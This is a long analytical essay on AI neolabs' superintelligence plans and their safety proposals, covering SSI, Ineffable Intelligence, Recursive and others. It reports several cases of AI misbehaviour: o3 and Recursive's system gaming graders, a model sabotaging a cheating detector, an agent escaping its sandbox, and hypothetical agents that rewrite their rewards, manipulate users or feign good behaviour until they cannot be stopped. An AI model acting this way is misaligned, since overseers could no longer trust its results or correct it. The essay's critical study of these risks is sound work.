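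Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, possibly trillions or quadrillions of them, so humans would be a tiny fraction of the beings the system cared about. He argued that care for sentient life therefore looks like the wrong criterion if the goal is for people to keep some control over the future. Sutskever agreed that it might not be the best criterion, but said that the idea still had merit and that companies would benefit from a short list of such ideas to choose from. He added that capping the power of the strongest system would address many of these concerns.

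Mowshowitz made the same point more strongly. He saw no grounds for thinking that people would keep control, or even survive for long, alongside AIs with no special concern for them. Sutskever seems to have allowed for this concern, since he said later in the interview that the first real superintelligence should care for sentient life, care for people, be democratic, or combine these. But the choice among them matters a great deal, because a system devoted to all sentient life might sacrifice human interests for a larger number of AIs, while a system devoted to people would not.

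Even if developers agreed on the aim, they would not know how to train for it. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and nobody can score care directly. Developers could reward kind behaviour, but a system might learn to behave kindly only when somebody is judging it. Sutskever also said that if a sufficiently powerful system pursued a sensible goal such as care for sentient life very single-mindedly, "we might not like the results". For instance, it might keep everyone sedated to prevent suffering.

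Sutskever's best reason to think the training problem has a solution comes from evolution. People care intensely about what others think of them, even those with severe mental conditions. It is easy to see how genes could make people want food that smells good, because smell has a sensor. But no sensor detects social standing, and the brain must do a lot of processing to work it out. Evolution still somehow made people care about their standing, and did so fairly recently.

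Sutskever doesn't know how genes make people care about complicated things. He described one theory, that genes mark a fixed place in the brain and make people care about whatever activates it. He then rejected it because some children who lose half of their brain to surgery still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. The human example suggests that a simple process can produce a complicated concern, but it doesn't show how to do the same with an AI.

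Human emotion may also be a poor model for safety. Patel suggested that emotions might be an alignment success, because these old drives still guide people in the modern world. Mowshowitz called the record highly mixed and thought that superintelligences aligned only this well would be a disaster. For example, people evolved a desire for sex because it led to children, but contraception lets them satisfy that desire without having children. An AI could likewise satisfy its version of care in a way its makers didn't expect.

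### Limits on the strongest systems

Sutskever wanted somebody to cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, but he didn't know how. He expects several superintelligences to appear at about the same time, and thinks one running on a continent-sized computer cluster could be extremely powerful. He said it would be nice if people could restrain such systems or if there were "some kind of agreement or something". Mowshowitz took this to mean an agreement among the AIs, which he thought would probably leave people out, but Sutskever may have meant one among companies or governments. Mowshowitz also doubted that a cap was a coherent idea.

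Sutskever's other remarks suggest limits that a developer could build into the system. He said it might not be a reinforcement learning agent in the usual sense, which pursues a single reward without end. He noted that people tire of one reward and go after another, and that the US government consists of three parts that are always fighting each other. He also thought a superintelligence could be narrow and still useful. He did not develop any of these ideas, and a narrow system doesn't fit well with his description of a superintelligence as a student who can learn any job.

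Altman and Brockman published a more detailed proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a year later, on 30 November 2026. It gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The argument for limits resembles Sutskever's worry about systems that pursue even sensible goals. Altman and Brockman wrote that perfectly aligned AI might not be enough, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

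Sutskever spoke of capping the most powerful system. OpenAI's proposal would limit how far any AI may exceed people, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. According to Constantin, the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is more practical than anything Sutskever suggested, because a company can at least try to test its monitoring. But the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

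In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is slightly unfair, because an outside judge could stop companies if they had to demonstrate adequate safeguards to that judge before each step. Without such a judge, each company would decide for itself whether it had done enough, as SSI does under its promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities.

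OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point, so a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Constantin reported that OpenAI calls the score its "closest approximation of model IQ".

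Perplexity would be a poor way to limit the system Sutskever describes. His superintelligent 15-year-old might know little at first and predict text on most subjects rather badly, and so fall well under a limit. The danger would be how quickly it learned afterwards. A cap would have to cover its speed of learning, or somebody would have to measure the system repeatedly while it worked. It is also unclear how to express a limit "relative to people" in perplexity, since people don't normally guess the next word or need to be good at it.

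### People who merge with AI

Sutskever thinks things could go well for quite some time if the first few very powerful systems care for people or for sentient life. He is less sure about the long run. One possibility is that everyone has a personal AI that does what they ask. It earns money for its owner, argues for the owner's interests in politics and sends a short report, to which the owner replies "great, keep it up". Sutskever objects that the owner no longer takes part in anything, which he called a precarious position.

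Sutskever suggested that people could become part AI through an advanced version of Neuralink's brain implants, though he said twice that he did not like this solution. The person would understand whatever the AI understood, and so would be fully involved in what the AI did.

Mowshowitz praised Sutskever for admitting that nobody knows of a great solution, but wrote that the implants would not meaningfully solve any of the problems. People who hand more decisions to AI would still do better than people who don't, so control would keep moving to AI. That seems right, at least for implants that only share understanding, because a person can understand the AI's decisions without being the one who makes them. Sutskever's proposal needs the human part to keep making the decisions, and he did not explain why it would once the AI part was much better at making them.

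The idea also depends on alignment instead of replacing it. Nobody would want an implant connected to a system whose values they didn't trust.

### The missing method

Patel asked more than once how SSI would make machines learn as people do. Sutskever replied that he had many opinions, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" and this was one that was not.

Davies (2025), in *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Sutskever had avoided the essential question. In the interview, Sutskever says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent system, forecasts one within 5 to 20 years, and spends much of his time on what the world will be like afterwards. Davies asked what the public should make of experts who say that superintelligence is within reach but cannot say why. A commenter asked why the forecast was not 5 to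 20 months, or 50 to 200 years.

Sutskever has a partial answer. He takes the fact that people learn quickly and reliably as proof that such learning is possible, and companies often keep research secret. But that possibility is no reason to expect a machine version by any particular date, and Sutskever gave no other reason. The forecast is best treated as the guess of a researcher with an unusually good record.

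The secrecy is a bigger problem for the safety claim than for the forecast, because if SSI builds a fast learner, outsiders will be able to see that it learns fast but not whether it will stay safe as it learns. SSI could help by publishing its alignment research. But if Sutskever is right that generalisation lies behind both problems, competitors might also learn how to build the learner from a paper on how to make values generalise. His theory therefore gives SSI a reason to withhold the research that would let outsiders judge its safety claim.

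Sutskever expects the companies to settle on similar alignment strategies as AI becomes more powerful. He said they would talk to each other and would all want their first real superintelligence to be aligned and to care for people or sentient life. Mowshowitz pointed out that this describes a shared goal, and that companies can share a goal even if no workable strategy for reaching it exists. He called Sutskever's thinking about alignment "relatively shallow" in important ways, but considered Sutskever ahead of most others for knowing that he did not have the answers.

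### His predictions a year later

Sutskever divided recent AI history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, when companies improved their models mainly by using more data and computing power. He thought the age of scaling was ending. The supply of text is finite, and he believed that 100 times more scale would make a difference but would not transform AI. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out".

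They have not petered out yet. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the proof as having thrown the mathematical world into disarray. Nobody could have trained a model on the solution, because none existed, and it is hard to see how a student who had only memorised the techniques could have found it.

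The comparison with the drilled student might still hold in other kinds of work. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so a model could excel at mathematics but be slow to learn an ordinary office job. Sutskever also expected models to keep improving for a while and gave no date for the slowdown. But progress did not fade in 2026, so anyone who took him to mean that it soon would was wrong.

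Pre-training is also still in use. Anthropic planned to start pre-training its next model in November 2026 but postponed it until January. Landymore reported that the main reasons Anthropic gave were security and alignment, so the delay does not indicate that pre-training has stopped producing better models.

Sutskever's remark about 100 times more scale is harder to test, because companies change their methods while they increase their scale, and outsiders can't easily separate the two. For the same reason, he may be partly right about a return to research. Mowshowitz doubted that research had ever stopped, and argued that a steady supply of new ideas is already part of what companies do. If so, the prediction that current methods will peter out is difficult to check, since a supporter could credit any large advance to a new idea.

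Sutskever's predictions about how companies would behave have been more accurate. He predicted that they would become "much more paranoid" about safety once AI started to feel powerful to the people who build it, and that fierce competitors would work together on safety. In December 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that this did not match what he had seen so far. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment it was supposed to run in. Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks, and Landymore reported that the company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

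These are the companies' own accounts, and the delays are short. The companies have made more progress on caution than on cooperation, since the shared limits are still only a proposal. OpenAI said its pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin, and it wants common rules so that careful companies do not fall behind.

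## Ineffable Intelligence: superintelligence through reinforcement learning

David Silver published his method before he had a company, unlike Sutskever, who has kept his secret. Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, another pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI will become superhuman by learning mostly from its own experience instead of from human data. In January 2026, Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver had left to found Ineffable Intelligence, a lab based in London.

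### The company and its backers

Ineffable's mission is to "make first contact with superintelligence", according to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026). The company wants to build what it calls a superlearner, a system that keeps discovering knowledge and skills without relying on human data. Tech.eu also quotes a passage from Silver's statement on the company's website about the ambition of reinforcement learning and the discovery of new knowledge. Neither the mission nor the quoted passage mentions safety.

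Silver discussed AI safety before he founded the company. He backed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On a DeepMind podcast, he outlined how a system might adjust its goals when it upset people, but said "I don't want to claim that we have the answers" and that an enormous amount of research remained.

On 27 April 2026, Ineffable announced that it had raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, the largest seed round ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. The venture capital firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, and Nvidia and Google also invested. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Like SSI in 2025, Ineffable depends for computing power on a shareholder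 that develops competing models.

The British state is a small investor. The government-owned British Business Bank invested $20 million. The government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund (UK government, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*) also invested, but did not disclose the amount. The fund's stakes are typically worth £1 million to £10 million (DSIT, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, 2026). If this one was typical, public money made up at most about 3% of the round.

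Besides investing in Ineffable, Sovereign AI (2026) said it was supporting the company and other startups with visas and access to the UK's largest AI supercomputers. Its announcement justified the investment by citing Silver's record and the benefits of building AI in Britain. It did not mention safety or attach any public conditions, although providing supercomputers would put the government in a good position to ask for them.

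Silver has promised to give away everything he earns from his shares through the charity Founders Pledge. Tech.eu expects this to come to several billion dollars. The pledge weakens one reason to doubt his motives, since he will not get richer by rushing. But his investors still want a return, and he could have reasons other than money to hurry.

In September 2026 Ineffable hired six people it calls cofounders. Four came from DeepMind, and three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top human players at the video game StarCraft II. Kahn listed the six roles as reinforcement learning, science, research engineering, computing infrastructure, "mission acceleration", and a combined computing, fundraising and operations post. None of these roles, which are among the company's most senior, is a safety or alignment role, though other employees may do that work.

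### What AlphaZero learned without people

The best evidence for Silver's approach comes from board games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, without human games. It began by playing almost at random against itself. For each position, a neural network rated the possible moves and estimated who would win. The program used these ratings and estimates to search several moves ahead before choosing a move. After each game it received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

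Training then brought the network's estimates closer to the actual result, and its suggested moves closer to those the program had preferred after looking ahead. The improved network played the next set of games, so its opponent improved too. Silver and Sutton think a learner eventually gets too good to learn much from any fixed collection of data, and an opponent that keeps improving solves that problem.

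AlphaZero found strategies that were new to human experts and changed how people play chess and Go. The size of the improvement is clearest in AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that also learned Go without human games. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an article by Sequoia partners Huang and Lin, puts its rating at more than 5,000, compared with about 3,700 for a version that had started from human games. On the Elo scale that Go and chess programs use, every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a lead of 1,300 points means odds of nearly 1,800 to one. DeepMind had also improved the network's design, so leaving out human games does not account for the whole gain.

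Go suits this method almost perfectly. A computer can easily play millions of games, and the winner is always clear. The reward is exactly what the programmers want, so a program cannot get a high score while playing badly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that reinforcement learning did not extend from such closed problems to real ones, which have many possible rewards, most of them hard to define. The field therefore turned to language models, which learned a huge range of tasks from human writing.

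### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton think the field lost something in that change, because a model that imitates people can become competent at what people already do, but a new theorem or technology isn't in the human data. Like Sutskever, they expected good data to run out, and they wrote that progress from imitation was already slowing.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes that AI systems should learn from long streams of experience. Such an agent would keep learning for months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation, and it could take steps that seem useless or even harmful at first but help it reach a long-term goal. For example, a health assistant could follow someone's sleep and exercise over many months and adjust its advice based on the results.

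The agent would also act on its own, by running programs, operating laboratory equipment or using a computer as people do. It would learn a world model to predict the results of its actions. Before making a recommendation, the health assistant could predict and compare how recommending a gym or a podcast would affect the user's heart rate and sleep.

The most important change is to the reward. Companies often train language models on the opinions of people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement" and argue that it limits performance, because the model cannot learn a strategy whose value the judge doesn't see. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from the results of acting on the answer. For example, the reward for a cake recipe would come from someone who has eaten the cake rather than an expert who has only read the recipe.

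Their example of the transition is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a program to check them. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

AlphaProof supports the argument for grounded rewards, but it does not show that systems should avoid human data, because its own training began with some. The AI involved in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis may also have learned from human text, as most leading models have. If so, starting from human knowledge did not stop it from going further.

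Ineffable seems to have chosen a stricter version of the plan than the essay requires. Huang and Lin describe it as "no pre-training, no human data to shortcut the system", and say the superlearner could rediscover language, science and mathematics for itself. If so, it has to work out a great deal that other companies' models learn easily from human data. It may also lack something that helps make those models safe.

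### A reward that users can correct

The essay's safety proposal takes up only a few paragraphs. Silver and Sutton begin with the problem that an agent pursuing a single measurement would not be a useful general assistant. They want an agent that people can steer "reliably towards arbitrary user-desired behaviours", which is closest to the idea of safety as obedience.

Their solution is to let the reward change. A user states a goal in ordinary words, such as "improve my fitness". A second neural network, the reward function, takes in what the user says and what the sensors measure, and produces a single number. For fitness, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps. If the user says they are unhappy with the results, the reward function changes how it selects and combines the measurements.

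Silver and Sutton call this a two-level optimisation. They describe it in words, but a simple version is easy to write down. Let *w* stand for the weights that the reward function gives to the different measurements, and π for a way of behaving:

- Lower level: π*(*w*) is the behaviour that earns the most reward under the weights *w*.
- Upper level: *w** is the set of weights for which the behaviour π*(*w*) gets the best feedback from the user.

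The lower level does most of the learning, because sensors produce measurements all day. The upper level needs only occasional feedback, so a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of learning. In a footnote, the essay also describes the whole arrangement as a single goal of pleasing the user, with the measurements as a means to that end.

Silver and Sutton claim several safety benefits. If an agent asked to make paperclips began to use up the world's resources, signs of human concern could change its reward before it went too far. An agent that keeps learning could also notice that it was upsetting people and stop, or adapt when equipment failed. Experiments in the physical world, such as drug trials, also take time, which may slow down any AI that tries to improve itself.

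The last of these benefits may not apply to Ineffable. Huang and Lin describe an agent that learns "in a world built to teach it", which sounds like a simulation, and simulations can run much faster than the real world. The ability to adapt to equipment failure also carries a risk, since an agent that learns to work around a broken machine might learn to work around a person trying to switch it off.

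Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. Such agents may also be harder to understand, because the two researchers expect them to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language. Developers who now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble would lose that check. The essay says of the adjustable reward that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

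### How to score well without getting fit

The fitness example shows both why the proposal is attractive and where it can go wrong. Suppose the reward function gives one point for each one-beat-per-minute drop in the user's resting heart rate, two points for each extra hour of sleep a night and one point for each extra 1,000 steps a day. The user starts with a resting heart rate of 72, six hours of sleep and 5,000 steps.

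After three months of good advice, the user has a heart rate of 67, sleeps seven hours and walks 8,000 steps. The agent earns 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 points, and the user really is fitter.

But the step counter only measures its own movement. The agent could have someone attach it to a machine that shakes paint tins, where it might record 30,000 steps. Even if the user's heart rate rose to 73 and their sleep stayed the same, the agent would earn −1 + 0 + 25 = 24 points, so reinforcement learning would favour this strategy.

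This is where the upper level should help. The user notices that nothing has improved and complains, and the reward function cuts the value of 1,000 steps to a tenth of a point. Good advice now earns 7.3 points and the paint shaker only 1.5. The correction has worked, but it has also made sleep more important relative to steps. Suppose the agent can get the user to take sedatives, so that the user sleeps ten hours, walks only 3,000 steps and has a resting heart rate of 70:

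| What the agent does | Points under the first reward | Points after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gives good advice | 10 | 7.3 |
| Puts the step counter on a paint shaker | 24 | 1.5 |
| Sedates the user | 8 | 9.8 |

The correction removed one way of cheating and made another the agent's best option. Several rounds of complaints and corrections might produce a decent reward for a simple fitness app. This process is less reassuring with a very capable agent, which might find a new trick each time, including some that the user can't detect or undo. The agent could also manipulate the user's complaints. A false chart of steady progress might please the user more than slow but real improvement, and so get better feedback at the upper level.

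### Steven Byrnes's objection

The paint shaker and sedatives examples come from Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who specialises in this kind of reinforcement learning. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agreed with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI would probably consist of agents that learn from experience, but argued that their plan would produce something like a human sociopath, which cooperates when that serves its goals and otherwise turns on people.

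Byrnes distinguishes two ways training can fail. The reward itself can be wrong, as with the step counter, or the reward may be right but the agent learns to pursue something else. An agent that plans ahead relies on a value function, its own estimate of what is good, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. A bad result would normally correct the estimate, but the correction would come too late if the agent had already copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward.

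He gives the example of the many people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though the brain would reward them for taking it. Some addicts take medicine that stops the drug from feeling good, which amounts to editing their own reward. We approve of this in people, but a developer who relies on the reward to control an AI would have a serious problem if the AI did the same.

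Byrnes thinks the two-level design does not help, because it only chooses among rewards that are all dangerous. He imagines a reward function that can put different weights on 100 measurements and calls it a "100-dimensional snake pit". He says he had to guess at some details because the essay is vague. The footnote suggests that the real goal is to please the user, and Byrnes replies that an agent with this goal could force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback.

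Developers already fix bad rewards all the time, as Silver and Sutton could point out. If a simulated boat scores points by spinning in circles instead of finishing the race, they switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes accepts that this works now and expects it to keep working for a while, but only until an agent plans well enough to expect the correction. Such an agent would treat the developers as an obstacle and behave well until they could no longer stop it. The research could therefore produce good results for years and then fail suddenly.

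This is the strongest part of his argument because it explains why success in the laboratory would not settle whether the system is safe. Silver answers the paperclip problem by saying the system would adapt "the moment it starts to create too many paperclips". His answer assumes that people can see the harm in time and that the agent still lets them change its reward. An agent with the wrong goal would have a reason to prevent both.

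Byrnes is less convincing when he says every reward of this kind leads to disaster. He supports the claim with examples and an offer to find the flaw in any reward someone writes down, which is a good challenge but not a proof. He himself thinks a safe reward probably exists, since people can be both very capable and kind, but he doesn't think anyone has found it.

One possible fix is to reward only short-term results. An agent whose goal is to improve your fitness over the next hour has little reason to take over the world. Byrnes points to work by other DeepMind researchers on MONA, a method meant to avoid the danger of a model learning long plans that people don't understand. But Silver and Sutton see finding strategies beyond human understanding as the purpose of their approach. Byrnes thinks MONA limits a model's abilities too much, so he sees no easy way to resolve the conflict.

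Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes responded. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton suggested that people were projecting their fears onto AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes objected that Sutton readily predicts the abilities of future AIs from how their algorithms work, and could do the same for their motives. Byrnes is right, because the essay makes detailed predictions about systems that did not exist when it appeared. Two months later, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes still called the problem serious and unsolved.

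### What human data contributes to safety

Byrnes does not think that today's language models are sociopaths, because they learn to produce what a person would have written and so pick up human habits, including ordinary decency. When a language model acts kindly, that is some evidence that it will continue to. This reasoning matters a great deal for Ineffable, because an agent that learns only from rewards might understand people equally well but would have no reason to copy them unless doing so increased its reward.

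A superlearner with no human data would lack this head start. The essay's safety proposal also wouldn't work at first as written, because a user cannot tell a system to "improve my fitness" before it has learned any language. Ineffable would need another way to control the system's early goals. It could start the system in a simulated world where mistakes harm nobody, but would then have to show that the goals learned there were still safe in the real world.

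### Models that cheat

Experiments with language models show that reward exploitation is a practical problem. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluator METR reported cheating by OpenAI's model o3 on two sets of tasks, mostly in software and AI research. METR found cheating in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) on the first set and 39 of 128 (30%) on the second. It thought the rates differed mainly because the model could see how the scoring worked in the second set.

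In one task, o3 had to make a program run faster. It searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already worked out, and submitted it. It also interfered with how the scoring program measured time. METR asked the model ten times whether the user wanted this kind of behaviour, and it answered no every time. This fits Byrnes's point that a system can know what people want without acting on it.

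Another experiment tested whether cheating leads to worse behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues gave an Anthropic model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tests. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

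The experiment shows that a flaw in one reward can affect behaviour elsewhere. It doesn't show how often this would happen by itself, because the researchers had taught the model how to cheat. They also found a simple remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases. Their explanation is that the model had learned from human text to connect cheating with being a bad character, and the instruction broke the connection. If that is right, the remedy may not work on a superlearner, which would have read no human text.

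In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reported that he is concerned because training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. It now looks too optimistic to say, as Byrnes did in April 2025, that o3's dishonesty was probably a minor fault that companies would soon correct without new ideas.

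The three-year forecast is Christiano's personal judgement, but the experiments support his description of the problem. Silver's grounded rewards would solve part of it. A model rewarded for a patient's recovery gets no reward for advice that merely sounds good to a doctor. But it could still increase its reward by interfering with the instruments that measure the recovery. Silver and Sutton's upper level also brings back a human grader, whom the model could mislead.

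## Recursive Superintelligence, Core Automation and Discovery Loop: AI that does AI research

Recursive Superintelligence, Core Automation and Discovery Loop, three neolabs that launched in 2026, have built their plans around self-improving AI. They want AI systems to take over the work of AI researchers and use the results to make better AI systems. Sutskever thought too many companies were already pursuing this idea.

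The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The three labs are starting before such a machine exists, with writing code and running experiments, parts of AI research that current models can already do.

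### Recursive

Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, runs Recursive Superintelligence, which now calls itself Recursive. His co-founders include Jeff Clune, who has studied self-improving AI for more than a decade. The company came out of secrecy in May 2026, having raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, Google's venture arm, co-led the investment (GV, *Recursive Superintelligence*). In July, Recursive (2026) announced a $410 million agreement to use Amazon's cloud over several years, nearly two-thirds of what it had raised.

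Recursive's home page gives its mission as "recursive self-improving superintelligence to automate knowledge discovery". The company plans to begin with AI research and then move on to other sciences. In a short safety commitment on the same page, it says it "will prioritize safety" and wants people to get as much good as possible from its system at lower risk. The first statement suggests that Recursive would choose safety over speed if the two conflicted, but the second describes a trade-off. The company does not define "safe" or set a condition under which it would stop.

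In a personal essay, *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune writes that he has lost sleep over the question for years. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and end poverty, and that these benefits outweigh the risks. He also believes people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so researchers who care about safety should be among those who build it.

Even if somebody will eventually build the technology, another well-funded company can make it arrive sooner and leave less time to solve alignment, which weakens the argument from inevitability. Clune could reply that larger companies are already doing this work and that Recursive changes the date very little. But if Recursive has that little influence, it may also be unable to make the outcome safer.

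Clune promises that Recursive will increase its safety work "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful. SSI's founders promised to always keep safety ahead of capabilities. Clune's wording would allow safety work to come after advances in capabilities, and it depends on someone at the company noticing the need in time.

### Core Automation

Jerry Tworek founded Core Automation in 2026 after seven years at OpenAI, where he helped develop the company's reasoning models. He wants to build "the most automated AI lab in the world", according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*.

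Tworek thinks a neolab would lose if it trained the same kind of model as OpenAI and Anthropic. In an interview reported by 许 in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年*, he said the main obstacle to faster progress is now the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. He thinks it has lasted so long because alternatives were too hard to test. A researcher had to write very difficult code, then persuade managers to provide a team and enough computing power for a larger test. AI agents now make the code easy to produce, and Core Automation hopes to use them to find a design that keeps learning from its users after release.

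Even when code is cheaper, the larger test still costs money, and Core Automation has much less than the other two labs. It has raised a confirmed $100 million from investors including Nvidia, at a $1 billion valuation, according to Sacra's investment-research page *Core Automation*. In August it was seeking up to $500 million more, according to a regulatory filing reported by Axios (2026).

Neither the aims that The Decoder reported at the launch nor Sacra's long profile includes a safety commitment. The three risks Sacra lists are all commercial, such as running out of money before the research pays off. This omission is serious because the company wants its models to keep learning after release, so it will face the same testing problem that Sutskever's student poses.

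### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years to found Discovery Loop in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. In December, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had raised $1.2 billion. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also invested. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Google also supplies the company's cloud computing, as it does for Ineffable.

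Discovery Loop's mission is to build AI that can "automatically solve important problems" in machine learning, science and engineering. It will start with machine learning and use the results to improve its own technology. Neither its home page nor Dean's announcement mentions superintelligence or safety. The closest they come is a hope that the company's AI will be "a deeply positive, empowering force for humanity".

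Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside investors' returns. This duty could be a safeguard if the stated benefit were safety, but Dean describes the aim as bringing the benefits of science and technology to the world "much faster", which directors could cite as a reason to hurry.

The investors include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned for years that people may lose control of AI. His investment may reflect his opinion of the founders, but outsiders can't learn from it what safety work the founders plan.

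FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* argues that neolab investors are betting against recursive self-improvement. It predicts that Discovery Loop will use other companies' frontier models more than it builds its own. Discovery Loop's home page also refers to using frontier models. If it continues to rely on other companies' models, the safety of its automated researchers will depend partly on the companies that trained those models.

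### How the research loop works

All three labs want to automate roughly the same cycle, in which a researcher proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment, judges the result and keeps what works. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) describes a system that carries out the whole cycle for a target that people have chosen.

In one task, the system had to train a small language model for five minutes on a single chip to predict text as well as possible. The score was in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so a lower score was better.

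The system might propose a new way for the model to remember recent words. It writes the code, trains the model for five minutes and looks at the score. It then repeats the test to rule out luck and checks for cheating. If the gain is real, it combines the change with others that worked and uses the result to choose its next experiment. It runs many of these lines of research at once.

The best previous solution, by dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents, scored 0.9372. Recursive's system started from the same original code as that group and reached 0.9109. It still reached 0.9344 when it started from a much more basic model. The company points out that the AI's training may already have covered many of the published techniques, so the results don't prove the system discovered them independently.

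Another task was to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to 79.7 seconds, and Recursive's system cut it to 77.5 seconds. The last task was to speed up 235 small programs that run on graphics chips. The system closed 18% of the remaining gap to the estimated limit.

Socher later said the system could "outperform years of human optimization". It did beat the records, and late improvements are usually the hardest. But on the task that originally took 45 minutes, the system removed 2.2 seconds after people had already removed almost 44 minutes.

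It is also unclear how much these small tasks reveal about training large models. The AI company Prime Intellect tested 18 models on a similar speed contest in 153 attempts lasting up to eight days. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* says the company has no strong conviction that methods found this way would work at larger scale or that developers would use them in practice.

### Which steps a program can check

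Programs can check part of each step, but some of the most important questions still need judgement:

| Step | A program can check | Somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Propose an idea | Whether the system has tried it before | Whether it is worth the computing time |
| Write the code | Whether the code runs and passes its tests | Whether the code really carries out the idea |
| Run the experiment | Whether the run finished and what it cost | Whether a small run is a good guide to a large one |
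| Judge the result | Whether the score improved by more than chance | Whether the score measures the right thing |
| Keep what works | Whether the change still helps alongside others | Whether it has side effects that nobody measured |

Tworek divides the work in much the same way at Core Automation, where people supply the insight and direction and agents carry out the experiments. He says agents are still poor at open-ended exploration and at forming precise hypotheses. He expects human researchers to matter for "at least" two more years, a minimum that 许's headline presents as a deadline. After that, he thinks, people will matter about as much to AI research as they now do to top-level chess.

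The system may cheat, which makes its results harder to judge. Recursive had to remove minor cheats from the earlier group's best solution to make a fair comparison. Its own system tried to cheat on all three tasks, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*. Some of the chip programs returned a stored answer instead of doing the calculation, and others exploited how the test measured time. METR had caught OpenAI's o3 using similar tricks a year earlier.

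Recursive made its checks stricter as new ways of cheating appeared, with help from people and AI. This is encouraging because it means a lab can improve its grader along with its AI researcher. But the company chose these tasks partly because cheating on them is relatively easy to detect.

### The slowest step limits the gain

Suppose researchers spend 30 days on a project: 3 choosing an idea, 12 writing code, 12 running the experiment and 3 judging the result. If AI writes the code in one day instead of 12, the project takes 19 days, so it is only about 1.6 times faster even though the coding is 12 times faster.

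The general rule is known as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole project becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

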